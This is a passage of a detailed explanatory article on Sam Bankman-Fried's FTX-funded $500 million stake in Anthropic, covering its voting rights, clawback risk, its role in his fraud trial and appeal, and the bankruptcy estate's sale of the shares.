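When Anthropic announced the round, it quoted both Amodeis, and neither mentioned Bankman-Fried. Dario Amodei said the company would study the "predictable scaling properties" of AI systems and how new abilities and safety problems can appear unpredictably as the systems grow. Daniela Amodei said the company was now focusing on having the right "culture and governance" to develop safe systems as it expanded.

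Anthropic's position in 2021 helps explain why it took the money. Its main rivals had rich companies to pay for their computing. OpenAI had Microsoft, and DeepMind was part of Google. Huxiu notes that Anthropic had no such partner, and if Tallinn is right, its founders were also wary of venture firms. That left very few people who could invest $500 million. Bankman-Fried was one of them, and he shared the founders' worries about AI.

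Venture money may also have been harder to get than Tallinn remembers. Anjney Midha, another early investor in Anthropic, has recalled taking the project to 22 investment firms in 2021 and being turned down by 21 of them, according to Huxiu. Investors like to tell stories about the firms that missed a famous company, and a refusal may have been about the terms more than about Anthropic, but 21 refusals are still hard to reconcile with Tallinn's confidence.

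Midha's story matters more for the Series B than for the Series A. Even if venture firms would have invested $124 million at a valuation of about $600 million, they might not have invested $500 million at six times that valuation a few months later. Without Bankman-Fried, Anthropic would probably have found some money, but it might have had to accept a smaller round or a lower valuation, or go to a large technology company sooner. The last option would have been awkward for founders who had left OpenAI after its deal with Microsoft.

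### What the money paid for

The round came to $14.5 million per employee. If each of the 40 employees cost Anthropic $500,000 a year in salary and other expenses, the whole staff would have cost $20 million a year, which the Series A alone could have covered for about six years. Anthropic planned to hire more people, but it plainly did not need $580 million for payroll, and most of the money was for computing.

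Anthropic wanted to train large models that would be safer from the start and need less correction after their main training. It also wanted better tools for looking inside a model to check that the safeguards worked. By April 2022 it had trained language models to be more "helpful and harmless", partly with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. It had also published a dataset that other laboratories could use to train models on human preferences, and it was setting up teams to study the effects of AI on policy and society.

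The announcement did not mention a commercial product, but Anthropic said it was working towards "usable, integrated AI systems that benefit society". Computing power that can train a large model for safety experiments can also train one for customers. The Series A had paid for a research group, which now had the means to train models on a much larger scale. Tallinn's worry about adding a competitor to the AI race therefore applied more strongly to this round than to the first.

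FTX's $500 million was 71% of everything Anthropic had raised by April 2022, but only about 0.4% of the total by October 2026. Anthropic already had $124 million from its Series A and only a few dozen people to pay, so Huxiu may overstate how close the company was to trouble when it concludes that FTX's money carried it through a difficult early period. But the Series A could not have paid for years of experiments on large models.

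## Voting rights and clawback risk after FTX collapsed

When FTX and Alameda filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, John J. Ray III and his team took control of what was almost certainly the largest outside stake in Anthropic. Their job was to raise money for creditors, and they had no reason to care about AI safety. Anthropic had to worry about what such a stockholder could make it do and whether the creditors could demand the return of the $500 million invested in Anthropic.

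### The rights Bankman-Fried received

Dario Amodei explained the terms of Bankman-Fried's investment in a 2025 profile in the newsletter Big Technology. He said Bankman-Fried had seemed like a good fit because he expected AI to advance quickly and cared about safety. But Amodei said he had seen enough red flags to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him non-voting shares. He described Bankman-Fried's actual conduct as "much, much, much more extreme and bad than I ever imagined".

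Amodei said this almost three years after the collapse, when he had good reason to stress how careful he had been. But press coverage of the bankruptcy sale in March 2024, more than a year before the profile, also described the shares as non-voting. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the company's charter by the AI-monitoring website AI Lab Watch, notes a separate category of "Non-Voting Preferred Stock". Anthropic could therefore issue such shares, although the category alone doesn't prove that Bankman-Fried's were among them.

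The charter also leaves no obvious place for an FTX director. In 2024 the board had five seats. AI Lab Watch expected the Long-Term Benefit Trust to control two of them from July and three from November. Holders of voting common stock filled one of the remaining two seats, and a group called the "Electing Preferred Holders" filled the other. A holder of non-voting shares would have had no vote on any of the five.

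A veto is harder to rule out, because investors often get rights through private contracts and Anthropic's Investors' Rights Agreement is not public. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, some decisions listed in that agreement once needed approval from either the preferred stockholders' director or 61% of the board. But Anthropic added that rule to its charter only after September 2023, when FTX was already bankrupt, and has since removed it. There is no sign that Bankman-Fried ever had a veto of his own.

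Amodei's explanation for the terms is less certain. Anthropic later gave Amazon and Google non-voting shares too, and nobody suggests that it did so because of red flags. The founders had left OpenAI partly over its deal with Microsoft, and they may have wanted to keep votes away from any very large investor. Both reasons could be true. If Amodei did distrust Bankman-Fried at the time, he still accepted his money while limiting his power.

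### What votes would have changed

Even if his shares had carried ordinary votes, Bankman-Fried could not have controlled Anthropic. If the company had about 328 million shares after his purchase, the Series A investors held 14.8% of them and the Series B investors held 15.7%. The remaining 70% or so belonged to the founders and employees or was set aside for future staff. Bankman-Fried would have needed many of the founders' votes to win an election.

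A veto over particular decisions would have been a more realistic danger. Preferred stockholders often vote separately on matters such as a merger or the creation of shares that rank ahead of theirs. Bankman-Fried had bought most of the Series B, so he would have decided any vote that required a majority of that series. The bankruptcy managers would then have inherited his veto and could have used it to hold up Anthropic's next funding round until someone bought them out. By withholding votes, Anthropic avoided this problem and the smaller risk that Bankman-Fried would interfere himself.

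Non-voting stockholders keep some legal powers. Delaware law lets them vote as a class on a charter amendment that would worsen the rights of their shares. In a public benefit corporation, holders of at least 2% of the stock can also sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. Clifton Bay Investments, the Alameda affiliate that owned the shares, was well above 2% throughout. But courts give directors wide discretion in such suits, and creditors who wanted cash had little to gain from one.

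### Influence without votes

The bankruptcy managers' main power was to choose a buyer. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake*, founders Dario and Daniela Amodei mostly stayed out of the sale, but they had the right to vet potential investors and in early 2024 told the bankers not to sell to Saudi Arabia. Their reasons reportedly included national security, the kingdom's relations with China and its human rights record.

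The founders objected to a Saudi fund buying the non-voting shares even though the fund, like FTX, could not have used them to elect a director, so they cared about more than votes. A large stockholder can become an obvious source of money in the next round, and its name can affect how governments and customers see the company.

Anthropic could object because its bylaws restrict transfers. In a warning about fraudulent share offers, Anthropic (2026) said that any sale without its board's approval is void and that it will not recognise the buyer as a stockholder. The warning came two years after the FTX sale, but the founders' right to vet buyers in 2024 suggests that a similar restriction already applied. The managers could look for the highest bidder, but Anthropic could probably block the buyers it disliked most.

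An investor can also gain influence by becoming hard to replace. Bankman-Fried had supplied most of Anthropic's early money, and the founders would have considered his opinion if they expected to ask him for more. But he provided neither computers nor customers, so once he had paid, he could threaten only to stay out of the next round.

This kind of dependence goes much further with Amazon and Google. Neither has a vote, although they held 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic when it listed in November 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, even if it doesn't use all the computing it pays for. Anthropic got 11% of its revenue through cloud companies' marketplaces in 2023, and about 44% between January and September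 2026.

These companies also sell AI models that compete with Claude. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they might put their own computing needs first, or use what they learn about its operations to compete with it. Lichtenberg adds that the marketplace arrangements let them see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Bankman-Fried never had nearly this much power over Anthropic, even when he was supplying most of its money.

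### How a clawback works

A clawback is a lawsuit in which a bankruptcy estate tries to recover money that the debtor paid out before it failed. The main federal rule, section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code, covers payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing. State laws often reach back four years. Bankman-Fried probably paid Anthropic in October 2021, about 13 months before the filing, so the payment was recent enough for a federal claim, as it would have been if he had paid in April 2022.

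The estate then has to prove one of two things. The first is that the debtor made the payment intending to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. This test concerns the debtor's intent, so the recipient may be innocent. The second is that the debtor received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was insolvent at the time, became insolvent as a result, or had too little capital left to run the business. This second claim doesn't require anyone to have been dishonest.

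A recipient that took the money in good faith can keep it up to the value of what it gave in return. Suppose an insolvent company spends $10 million on shares. If the shares are worth $10 million, the creditors have lost nothing, because they can sell the shares. If the shares are worth $6 million, the estate may be able to recover the other $4 million. If the company gives the $10 million to a charity instead, the estate may be able to recover all of it.

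A charity that accepted a donation in good faith can still face a clawback claim, because it gave the donor nothing that creditors can sell. Bankruptcy law does not count benefits to other people, such as research or malaria nets, as value to the donor. Congress protected some charitable gifts by individuals from claims based on inadequate value, but that protection does not cover gifts by companies.

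Effective Ventures, the charity group that then included 80,000 Hours, faced clawback risk because it had received grants from FTX and its foundation. In December 2023 it announced a settlement under which it would pay the estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from them in 2022. No one had to show that Effective Ventures knew about the fraud. Anthropic kept a sum almost 19 times as large as the settlement.

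### Could the estate have recovered Anthropic's $500 million?

Anthropic's best defence was that it had issued 44.5 million shares to Clifton Bay. To overcome this defence, the estate would have had to argue that Bankman-Fried had paid much more than the shares were worth, perhaps because he cared so much about AI safety that he ignored the price. That argument had some plausibility in November 2022, when Anthropic had no product and the market for technology shares was weak.

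The Series A price gives a rough idea of how large such a claim might have been. At $2.57 a share, Clifton Bay's holding would have been worth

44,539,240 × $2.57 = about $114 million

and the estate could have asked for the remaining $386 million. But that price was already several months old when Bankman-Fried invested, and Anthropic had been hiring and doing research in the meantime. The estate would also have had to explain why three of the earlier investors bought again in the Series B.

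A court judges value at the time of the payment, so Anthropic could not have defended itself simply by pointing to its later success. But that success removed any reason to sue. When the managers asked for permission to sell the shares in early 2024, they told the court that the shares had risen significantly in value, as ABI noted. They eventually received about $30 a share. If a court had undone the purchase, they would have had to return shares worth far more than the $500 million they would have got back.

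FTX could also have argued that its customers' deposits had paid for shares that went to another company, Clifton Bay. The Bankruptcy Code also lets a party that receives money through an intermediary keep it if that party gave value in good faith and did not know that the first payment was open to challenge. Anthropic gave its shares to the company that paid it, which should have been enough.

The good-faith part of the defence is harder to establish because Amodei had seen red flags about Bankman-Fried. Courts ask whether a recipient knew facts that would have made a reasonable person suspect fraud or insolvency, and then whether it looked into them. The profile doesn't specify what Amodei had noticed. Doubts about Bankman-Fried's judgement or temperament would justify keeping him off a board, but they are very different from knowing that he was spending customers' deposits. FTX's outside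 investors also missed the fraud. Based on public information, Anthropic would probably have won this argument.

The estate never publicly brought a claim against Anthropic, but it did pursue many others. Law360's *FTX Trading Ltd*, a summary of the bankruptcy case, records a September 2025 suit against a former executive over transfers that the trust handling recoveries said had paid for property in Maryland. The same month, the trust sued Genesis Digital, a bitcoin-mining company, for about $1.15 billion, claiming that Alameda had bought its shares at hugely inflated prices. So issuing shares doesn't make a company immune from clawbacks. If Anthropic had done badly after 2022, its lawyers might have had to defend that $11.23 price in court.

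### Replacing FTX's money

When FTX collapsed, Anthropic lost its largest backer and any further investment Bankman-Fried might have made, though there is no public evidence that he had promised more. The company kept the $500 million and raised another $450 million in a Series C in May 2023, led by the venture firm Spark Capital. Google had also invested by then. That autumn, Amazon and Google agreed to invest up to $6 billion more between them. Within a year of the bankruptcy, Anthropic had commitments for more than 12 times what it had received from FTX, and it had become much more dependent on large technology companies than on people connected to effective altruism. According to Big Technology's 2025 profile, Amodei had by then raised nearly $20 billion, including $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google.

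### Who holds the votes after the 2026 listing

Bankman-Fried invested before the Long-Term Benefit Trust could elect any of Anthropic's directors. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust would start with one of five board seats and gain a second and then a third as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. The trustees would also receive advance notice of certain important decisions.

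By October 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust could fill four of them. According to loops, holders of common stock had elected the two Amodeis, and holders of voting preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. But one of the trust's seats had been empty since May, so its directors held three of the six votes, short of a majority. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

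Anthropic reorganised its stock when it went public in November. The main rules are in the registration statement that Anthropic filed in October:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, up to 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general stockholder matters | No |
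| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

The founders' single share carries more votes than all the Class A shares combined, so the founders can elect every director the trust doesn't choose. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that this was the first time Anthropic's leaders had received extra voting power, and that the purpose was to help protect them from pressure by outside stockholders.

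The share's power also doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic the founders own. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that they can give away most of their fortunes without losing control, and that issuing new stock cannot dilute their 50.1%. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the share, its votes split the same way as those of Class A holders. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

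A new investor with a stake like Bankman-Fried's would now have little formal power even with voting shares. Class A stock carries 49.9% of the general vote, so someone who owned 13.56% of it would have about 6.8% of that vote and no say over the trust's directors. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon and Google could create many new voting shares by selling theirs, but this would only divide the same 49.9% among more holders.

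The founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a writer who follows the AI industry. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over after that. He also doubts that the trust is mainly an AI safety body. Its four trustees at the time of the filing were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

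## The Anthropic shares in Bankman-Fried's criminal case

Sam Bankman-Fried went on trial in Manhattan in October 2023 on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Prosecutors used the $500 million purchase of Anthropic shares as one of several examples of what he had done with FTX customers' deposits, though no count was specifically about Anthropic. His lawyers wanted the jury to know that Anthropic was raising money that autumn at several times the price he had paid.

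### How the money reached Anthropic

The main evidence came from Peter Easton, the accounting professor, who testified on 18 October. The transcript from Kavuri and colleagues shows that he started with a payment and traced the money backwards through the bank records.

Easton's most detailed example was Modulo Capital, a new hedge fund in the Bahamas. On 27 June, customers' money reached Alameda's bank account through a payment company, and Alameda sent $50 million to Modulo the same day. Easton also had an internal message in which Bankman-Fried asked for the payment. Larger payments followed in September. Easton couldn't tell which customers the money belonged to, but he found no other source for the payments and concluded that customers had paid for the whole investment.

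Most of the other purchases were harder to trace because Alameda's accounts held a mixture of money. For the venture firm K5, Easton could show only that customers had paid part of the price. The accounts had taken in $765 million from customers and $127 million from elsewhere, and K5 received $300 million. Even if every dollar of the $127 million went to K5, customers must have paid the other $173 million. The same subtraction gives a minimum for other investments he described, including one in SkyBridge Capital, Anthony Scaramucci's investment firm:

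| Investment | Payment, in millions of dollars | Money from other sources | Minimum from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Digital (larger payment) | 550.9 | 57.4 | 493.5 |
| K5 | 300 | 127 | 173 |
| Dave | 100 | 2.4 | 97.6 |
| SkyBridge Capital | 45 | 18 | 27 |

After Bankman-Fried's message about the $500 million invested in Anthropic, prosecutors showed the jury a chart of the route the money took. Customer deposits went through several Alameda accounts that received such deposits, then to an Alameda account that did not, and from there to Anthropic. Easton described the full $500 million as customer funds and mentioned no other money that could have covered part of it.

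This testimony fills only about a page of the transcript. Easton did not go through the individual transfers with the jury, as he had for Modulo, so the transcript gives his conclusion and the route the money took but not the bank entries behind them. The testimony covers only the buyer's accounts, and nothing in it suggests that Anthropic knew where the money came from.

FTX had no spare cash to invest. Easton found that it could not cover its customers' deposits more than a year before it collapsed, according to Axios' *SBF trial* (2023). CoinDesk's *‘Oh, Yes’: Accounting Prof Says Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX Definitely Mishandled Customers' Money* (2023) reports that when deposits peaked in June 2022, FTX had about $2 billion on hand and owed customers more than $11 billion. Buying shares that nobody could sell quickly made the shortage worse.

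Kavuri and colleagues go further and say that Bankman-Fried admitted at the trial that customers' deposits had paid for Anthropic. This is their own summary of his testimony, and it supported their argument that the shares belonged to customers. He told the same jury that he "did not take customer funds", by which he may have meant that Alameda had borrowed them. The bankruptcy managers did not dispute where the money came from. According to the objection, they told the bankruptcy court that misappropriated money, mixed together from various sources, had paid for the group's business ventures.

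The jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts, but no count required it to decide who had paid for the Anthropic shares. The tracing is therefore strong evidence rather than a jury finding.

### What jurors could hear about the shares

On 8 October, ten days before Easton testified, the U.S. government (2023) asked Judge Lewis Kaplan to keep the current value of the Anthropic shares out of the trial. Anthropic was seeking money from investors including Amazon and Google at a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion. At $20 billion, even the diluted 7.84% that Clifton Bay held in January 2024 would have been worth about $1.6 billion, more than three times what Bankman-Fried had paid.

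In the same letter, prosecutors date the purchase to April 2022, not October 2021. They had the bank records, so their date deserves some weight, but they may have taken it from the month of Anthropic's announcement.

Prosecutors argued that the value of the shares could only suggest to jurors that customers would get their money back. Kaplan had already ruled in June that an intention to repay was no defence. Prosecutors also warned that valuations of start-ups depend on guesses about future revenue. Investors had valued FTX itself at around $32 billion in 2022, and its shares were now worth nothing. Prosecutors said that if the jury heard about Anthropic, it would also need to hear about everything else FTX owned and owed, and the trial could turn into an argument over the bankruptcy.

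Bankman-Fried's lawyers replied two days later, after Caroline Ellison had finished her first day of testimony. They wanted to question her about the stake's valuation, according to Cryptonewz's *SBF's Lawyers Want to Ask Caroline Ellison About FTX's Anthropic AI Stake* (2023). In their letter, which The Block quotes, they called the value "squarely relevant" to answering the prosecution's opening statement and to their client's good faith. They argued that prosecutors had repeatedly brought up Alameda's venture investments, so the jury should hear how one had turned out.

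In another passage quoted by Blockworks, the lawyers argued that Anthropic's rise was part of the context for Ellison's testimony about expected value. The expected value of a gamble is its average result, with each outcome weighted by its probability. An investment with a one-in-ten chance of returning 20 times the money has an expected value of twice the stake, though it fails nine times out of ten. Someone who judges investments this way can make many bets that each look reckless and still expect to profit overall.

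Bankman-Fried's lawyers had a reasonable complaint about fairness, because jurors who hear about risky investments will probably assume that the money is gone. But Anthropic's price in October 2023 was poor evidence of what he had believed when he bought the shares, since most of the rise came after FTX had failed. One success is also weak evidence of whether he judged the odds well, especially when his lawyers picked it from a long list of investments because it had succeeded.

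Kaplan ruled for the prosecution. He gave his reasons in open court and then signed a written order on 16 October, according to CoinGape's *Judge Signs Major Order In Sam Bankman-Fried Lawsuit*. When Easton testified two days later, jurors learned that customers' deposits had bought $500 million of shares in an AI company, but not that the shares had since become much more valuable.

### Why a winning bet is not a defence

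Suppose a shop assistant takes $10,000 from the till on Friday and tells the owner that the money is in the safe. He bets it on a horse, wins $30,000, and returns the $10,000 on Monday. The owner has lost nothing, but the assistant lied to get the use of the money, and the owner bore the risk of a bet he had never agreed to. The assistant took the money before the race, so the result can't change whether he took it.

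American fraud law works much the same way. In their letter, prosecutors cited a 1980 appeal decision, *United States v. Sindona*, which held that the offence is complete once someone intends to misapply the money, and that later repayment is no defence. They also cited a 2006 appeal decision for the rule that fraudulently obtaining the use of someone's money for a time is enough. Kaplan told the jury that if Bankman-Fried had set out to deceive people and deprive them of their money "even if only for a period of time", an honest belief that they would eventually benefit could not excuse his lies.

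Bankman-Fried challenged both the instruction and the ruling on his investments before the federal appeals court in New York. Courthouse News reports that he pointed to Anthropic, where his $500 million investment had grown to between $1 billion and $1.4 billion. The court rejected his appeal on 12 June 2026. Parker (2026) wrote for the three judges in *United States of America v. Samuel Bankman-Fried* that whether the assets Bankman-Fried bought had gained value was "irrelevant" to whether he committed fraud.

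Parker relied heavily on *Kousisis v. United States*, which the Supreme Court had decided in 2025, after the trial. A painting contractor had lied to win public contracts and then done the painting properly. The Court held that a person commits federal fraud by using an important lie to get someone to hand over money under a contract, even if the person doesn't intend the victim to lose money. The ruling applied to Bankman-Fried because his appeal was still open, and undercut his main argument.

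His lawyers also argued that FTX was a special case because it let customers trade with borrowed money, and people who lend or borrow on such a platform agree to give up the use of some assets for a while. Parker replied that only some customers had chosen this kind of trading, and that none had agreed to let FTX pass their money to Alameda under false pretences.

Bankman-Fried's better argument was that Kaplan had applied the rule to only one side. In the October letter, prosecutors said they did not intend to offer evidence of how much victims would lose after the bankruptcy paid them. On appeal, his lawyers said the prosecution had nevertheless told the jury that the money was lost for good, while he could not show that some of it was invested in valuable shares. Parker assumed without deciding that this had been a mistake, and held that the evidence of guilt was too strong for the mistake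 to justify overturning the verdict.

That is probably right about the verdict. Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh all testified against Bankman-Fried, and Wang told jurors how he and Bankman-Fried had written Alameda's special privileges into FTX's code. A higher price for the Anthropic shares would not have contradicted their testimony. But if prosecutors said the money was permanently lost, the jury should have heard a response.

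### Short of cash or insolvent?

Bankman-Fried's broader defence, beyond the success of one investment, is that FTX was short of cash in November 2022 but never insolvent. A company is illiquid when it can't turn its assets into cash fast enough to pay the debts due now. It is insolvent, on the usual balance-sheet test, when its assets are worth less than its debts. Someone with a $500,000 house, no savings and a $100,000 bill due this afternoon is illiquid but solvent.

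Bankman-Fried was able to tell the jury much of this himself. He testified that in the autumn of 2022 he believed Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by about $10 billion, even after counting the $8 billion it owed FTX. He said this was why he had written on Twitter that FTX and its assets were "fine".

Two law professors, Ayres and Donohue (2024), made the fullest case for this view two months after the verdict. They argued that the $8 billion figure was a temporary shortage of cash and easily sold assets, which appeared when FTX's main competitor set off a run on the exchange. Customers wanted their money within days, and no firm with long-term investments can pay everyone at once. FTX's assets then gained value as crypto markets recovered. Ayres and Donohue objected that Kaplan had excluded the evidence of solvency and that no independent party had checked it.

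The Anthropic shares fit this account well because they were a real asset that could not be sold in a week and later brought in far more than they had cost. Bankman-Fried still held this position in November 2025, when he posted that even the bankruptcy managers had admitted FTX had more assets than liabilities before, on and after the day it filed for bankruptcy. He repeated it in a request for a new trial in 2026, and he complained to the *New York Times* that November that the managers had sold the Anthropic shares at all.

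Molly White, in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*, an article in her newsletter on the crypto industry, calls his definition of solvency novel. That seems unfair, since bankruptcy law normally compares a company's debts with the fair value of its property. The problem is how he values the property, because much of Alameda's wealth was in cryptocurrencies connected to FTX, and they lost value as customers fled. By his own testimony, Alameda's surplus fell within days from nearly $10 billion to "only a little bit above" zero, and he deleted the reassuring post. An estimate so close to zero is weak evidence that FTX was solvent when it failed, especially since his successor, John Ray, did not trust the group's accounts.

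The Anthropic shares could not have made much difference in November 2022. At the price Bankman-Fried had paid, they were worth about a sixteenth of the $8 billion shortfall. Even the profit of about $840 million when the managers sold them in 2024 would have covered only about a tenth of the shortfall. The 2024 price also doesn't show what the shares were worth on the day of the bankruptcy, when a buyer would have taken the risk that Anthropic might fail.

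A more basic problem with using solvency as a defence to the fraud charges is that FTX had promised customers more than solvency. It had told them that it kept their money safe and did not invest it. Banks, by contrast, openly lend out most of their deposits, so a bank that runs short of cash in a panic has not necessarily lied to anyone. When Bankman-Fried says that FTX was merely short of cash, he accepts that much of the customers' money was not available to withdraw. At the appeal hearing in November 2025, one of the judges suggested that the false statements had concerned whether customers could get their money when they asked for it.

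Prosecutors have dismissed the solvency claim as a false narrative, according to a March 2026 entry in *United States of America v. Bankman-Fried*, Law360's summary of the appeal case. But no jury has decided the question, and Kaplan treated it as irrelevant to guilt, so the conviction doesn't establish that FTX's assets were worth less than its debts. Ayres and Donohue are right on this point, although it helps Bankman-Fried's reputation more than his legal case.

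### The sentence and the forfeiture

Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison on 28 March 2024, followed by three years of supervised release. Just before the sentence, Bankman-Fried told the court that there were enough assets to repay customers at current prices and that there always had been. Fortune (2024) reports that he accepted responsibility for managing FTX badly but not for deceiving anyone.

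Kaplan also ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion, an amount close to the combined losses of FTX's customers, investors and lenders. Forfeiture takes away what a criminal gained from the crime. Courts often seize particular property, but if the defendant no longer has it, they can instead impose a money judgment, which is a personal debt.

Bankman-Fried argued that this was far too much. His lawyers said that people who bought FTX shares had received something for their money, so the court should count only the extra they had paid because of the fraud. Parker answered that even if that method was correct, Bankman-Fried had to prove what the shares would have been worth without the fraud, and he had not.

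His lawyers also argued that the forfeiture was an excessive fine, which the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. A fine is excessive if it is "grossly disproportional" to the seriousness of the crime. At the hearing in November 2025, the appeal judges suggested that $11 billion might be unconstitutionally large, Law360 reported, but they upheld it seven months later. Parker accepted that the sum was very large for a scheme in which many victims might recover their money. But he wrote that Congress had tied forfeiture to what the offender gained, and that the forfeiture was not unconstitutional just because Bankman-Fried could never pay it.

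The later success of Bankman-Fried's investments reduced the harm to victims, which is one of the factors courts consider when they judge whether a forfeiture is excessive. That made it more relevant to the forfeiture than it had been to his guilt, but it still did not help him, because he had obtained the same amount of money whatever Anthropic was later worth.

### The new-trial motion and the Supreme Court

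While the appeal was pending, Bankman-Fried, acting without a lawyer, asked Kaplan for a new trial. A defendant can request one years after a verdict if important evidence emerges that was not available at the trial. Kaplan denied the request on 28 April 2026. Bankman-Fried had already tried to withdraw it because he thought the judge would be unfair, but Kaplan refused that too, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026).

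Kaplan's reasons, which White quotes at length, weaken the complaint that he had hidden the solvency evidence from the jury. Kaplan wrote that the supposedly new facts were in substance the old ones, and that Bankman-Fried had conceded before the trial that they were "irrelevant, speculative, and unduly prejudicial". The prosecutors' 2023 letter supports at least part of this, noting that the defence had not opposed an earlier request to exclude arguments based on how much the bankruptcy had recovered. Bankman-Fried's lawyers fought for the Anthropic evidence in October 2023, but only after giving up much of the wider argument.

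Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon in the same week as the appeal ruling (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026). White reports that he asked for a "pardon after completion of sentence", which would restore rights such as voting but not release him early. She thinks President Trump is unlikely to help, partly because the crypto industry does not support Bankman-Fried.

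Bankman-Fried petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 September 2026. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, he asked the Court to decide whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in prosecutions of this kind and whether the forfeiture is constitutional. *Kousisis* does not entirely settle the first question. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that a defendant meant to cause a loss, but a lawyer could still argue that evidence about losses helps a jury decide whether the defendant meant to deceive anyone.

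The Supreme Court accepts very few of the cases brought to it, and no decision had been reported by early December 2026. If it ruled for Bankman-Fried on the evidence issue, he could get a new trial in which jurors heard what had happened to the Anthropic shares. If he won only on the forfeiture, he would owe less money but still have to serve his 25 years.

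## How the bankruptcy estate sold the shares

John Ray's team sold all of Clifton Bay Investments' Anthropic shares in two batches in the spring of 2024, after abandoning an attempt to sell the year before. As managers of a bankrupt group, Ray and its new directors had a duty to get as much as they reasonably could for the creditors. They could weigh speed and certainty against price, but they could not accept a lower bid because they liked the bidder's views on AI safety. The contract for the first batch let Clifton Bay withdraw before closing if its directors thought going ahead might breach their duty.

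FTX owed its creditors fixed sums in dollars. A customer who had kept a bitcoin on the exchange had a claim for its price on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, regardless of later price changes. FTX's *Disclosure Statement for Debtors’ Joint Chapter 11 Plan of Reorganization* (2024), written for creditors before they voted on the repayment plan, describes a main aim of the case as turning assets into cash until there was enough to repay everyone in full. By May 2024 the managers expected to have about $12.8 billion and forecast that customers would get back between 118% and 142% of their claims. The Anthropic shares brought in the equivalent of about a tenth of the $12.8 billion.

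Several of Bankman-Fried's other private investments sold at a loss. These are four that the managers sold one at a time in 2023 and early 2024, with the court's approval:

| Investment | Paid in, in millions of dollars | Sold for | Received per dollar paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia Capital fund | 50 | 45 | $0.90 |
| SCHF Cayman fund | 25 | 19.6 | $0.78 |
| Loan note from Dave, the banking app | 100 | 71 | $0.71 |
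| Loan note from Helix Nanotechnologies | 10 | 5 | $0.50 |

The buyers of the two notes might owe another $29 million and $3 million if certain events happen at the companies. Even then, the creditors would only break even on Dave and would still lose money on Helix, whereas they made a profit on Anthropic.

### The sale that stopped in 2023

The managers first tried to sell the shares in the first half of 2023. Their investment bank, Perella Weinberg Partners, let several potential buyers study private information about the stake for some months. In June it told them the sale was on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Said to Halt Sale of Stake in Buzzy AI Startup Anthropic* (2023), which relied on unnamed sources. Semafor had reported earlier that month that the stake was for sale.

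The reason for the halt is unclear. The managers may have expected a better price, since Anthropic had raised $450 million in May and investors were rushing into AI. They also had no urgent need for the cash, because serious work with creditors on a repayment plan began only that summer. But low bids or Anthropic's objections to particular bidders would explain the halt equally well.

Whatever the reason, the managers still had every share when Amazon and Google agreed to invest up to $6 billion in Anthropic that autumn.

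### The request to the court

On 2 February 2024, FTX asked Judge John Dorsey of the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware to approve rules for selling the shares, either privately or at auction. It also asked him to shorten the usual notice period so that he could hear the request on 22 February, with objections due by 15 February, The Block reported.

FTX's lawyers blacked out one number in the public filing, the "Reference Price" they hoped to get for the shares. They argued that publishing it might discourage higher offers. Bidders who knew the price would probably see little reason to offer more.

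The rules also let FTX sell the shares in stages. Its lawyers argued that doing so, and choosing the method each time, would make it easier to raise money, according to Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules*. ABI quotes them as wanting to choose "the most optimal and appropriate time". This flexibility probably helped FTX more than any gain in speed. The first Anthropic sale took 17 days from contract to court approval, compared with 20 days for the Sequoia sale under the ordinary procedure.

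Dorsey approved the request at the hearing on 22 February, but FTX's disclosure statement dates his approval to the 23rd and the sale contract dates the order to the 29th. The disclosure statement cites two docket entries for the order, so Dorsey may have signed an order and then a corrected version.

### Customers who claimed the shares

Four former FTX customers objected to the sale. Their lawyer was David Adler of McCarter & English, which describes the dispute in *FTX Can Cash Out $500M Investment in AI Biz*. In their limited objection, Kavuri and the others argued that Bankman-Fried had bought the shares with customers' deposits, so the shares belonged to customers and not to the bankrupt companies.

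Suppose a thief steals $100 and buys a painting that is later worth $300. The victim can sue for $100, but in some circumstances a court will treat the painting itself as the victim's property. If the thief is bankrupt, a victim with only a $100 claim has to share whatever is left with the other creditors, while a victim who owns the painting keeps its full $300 value.

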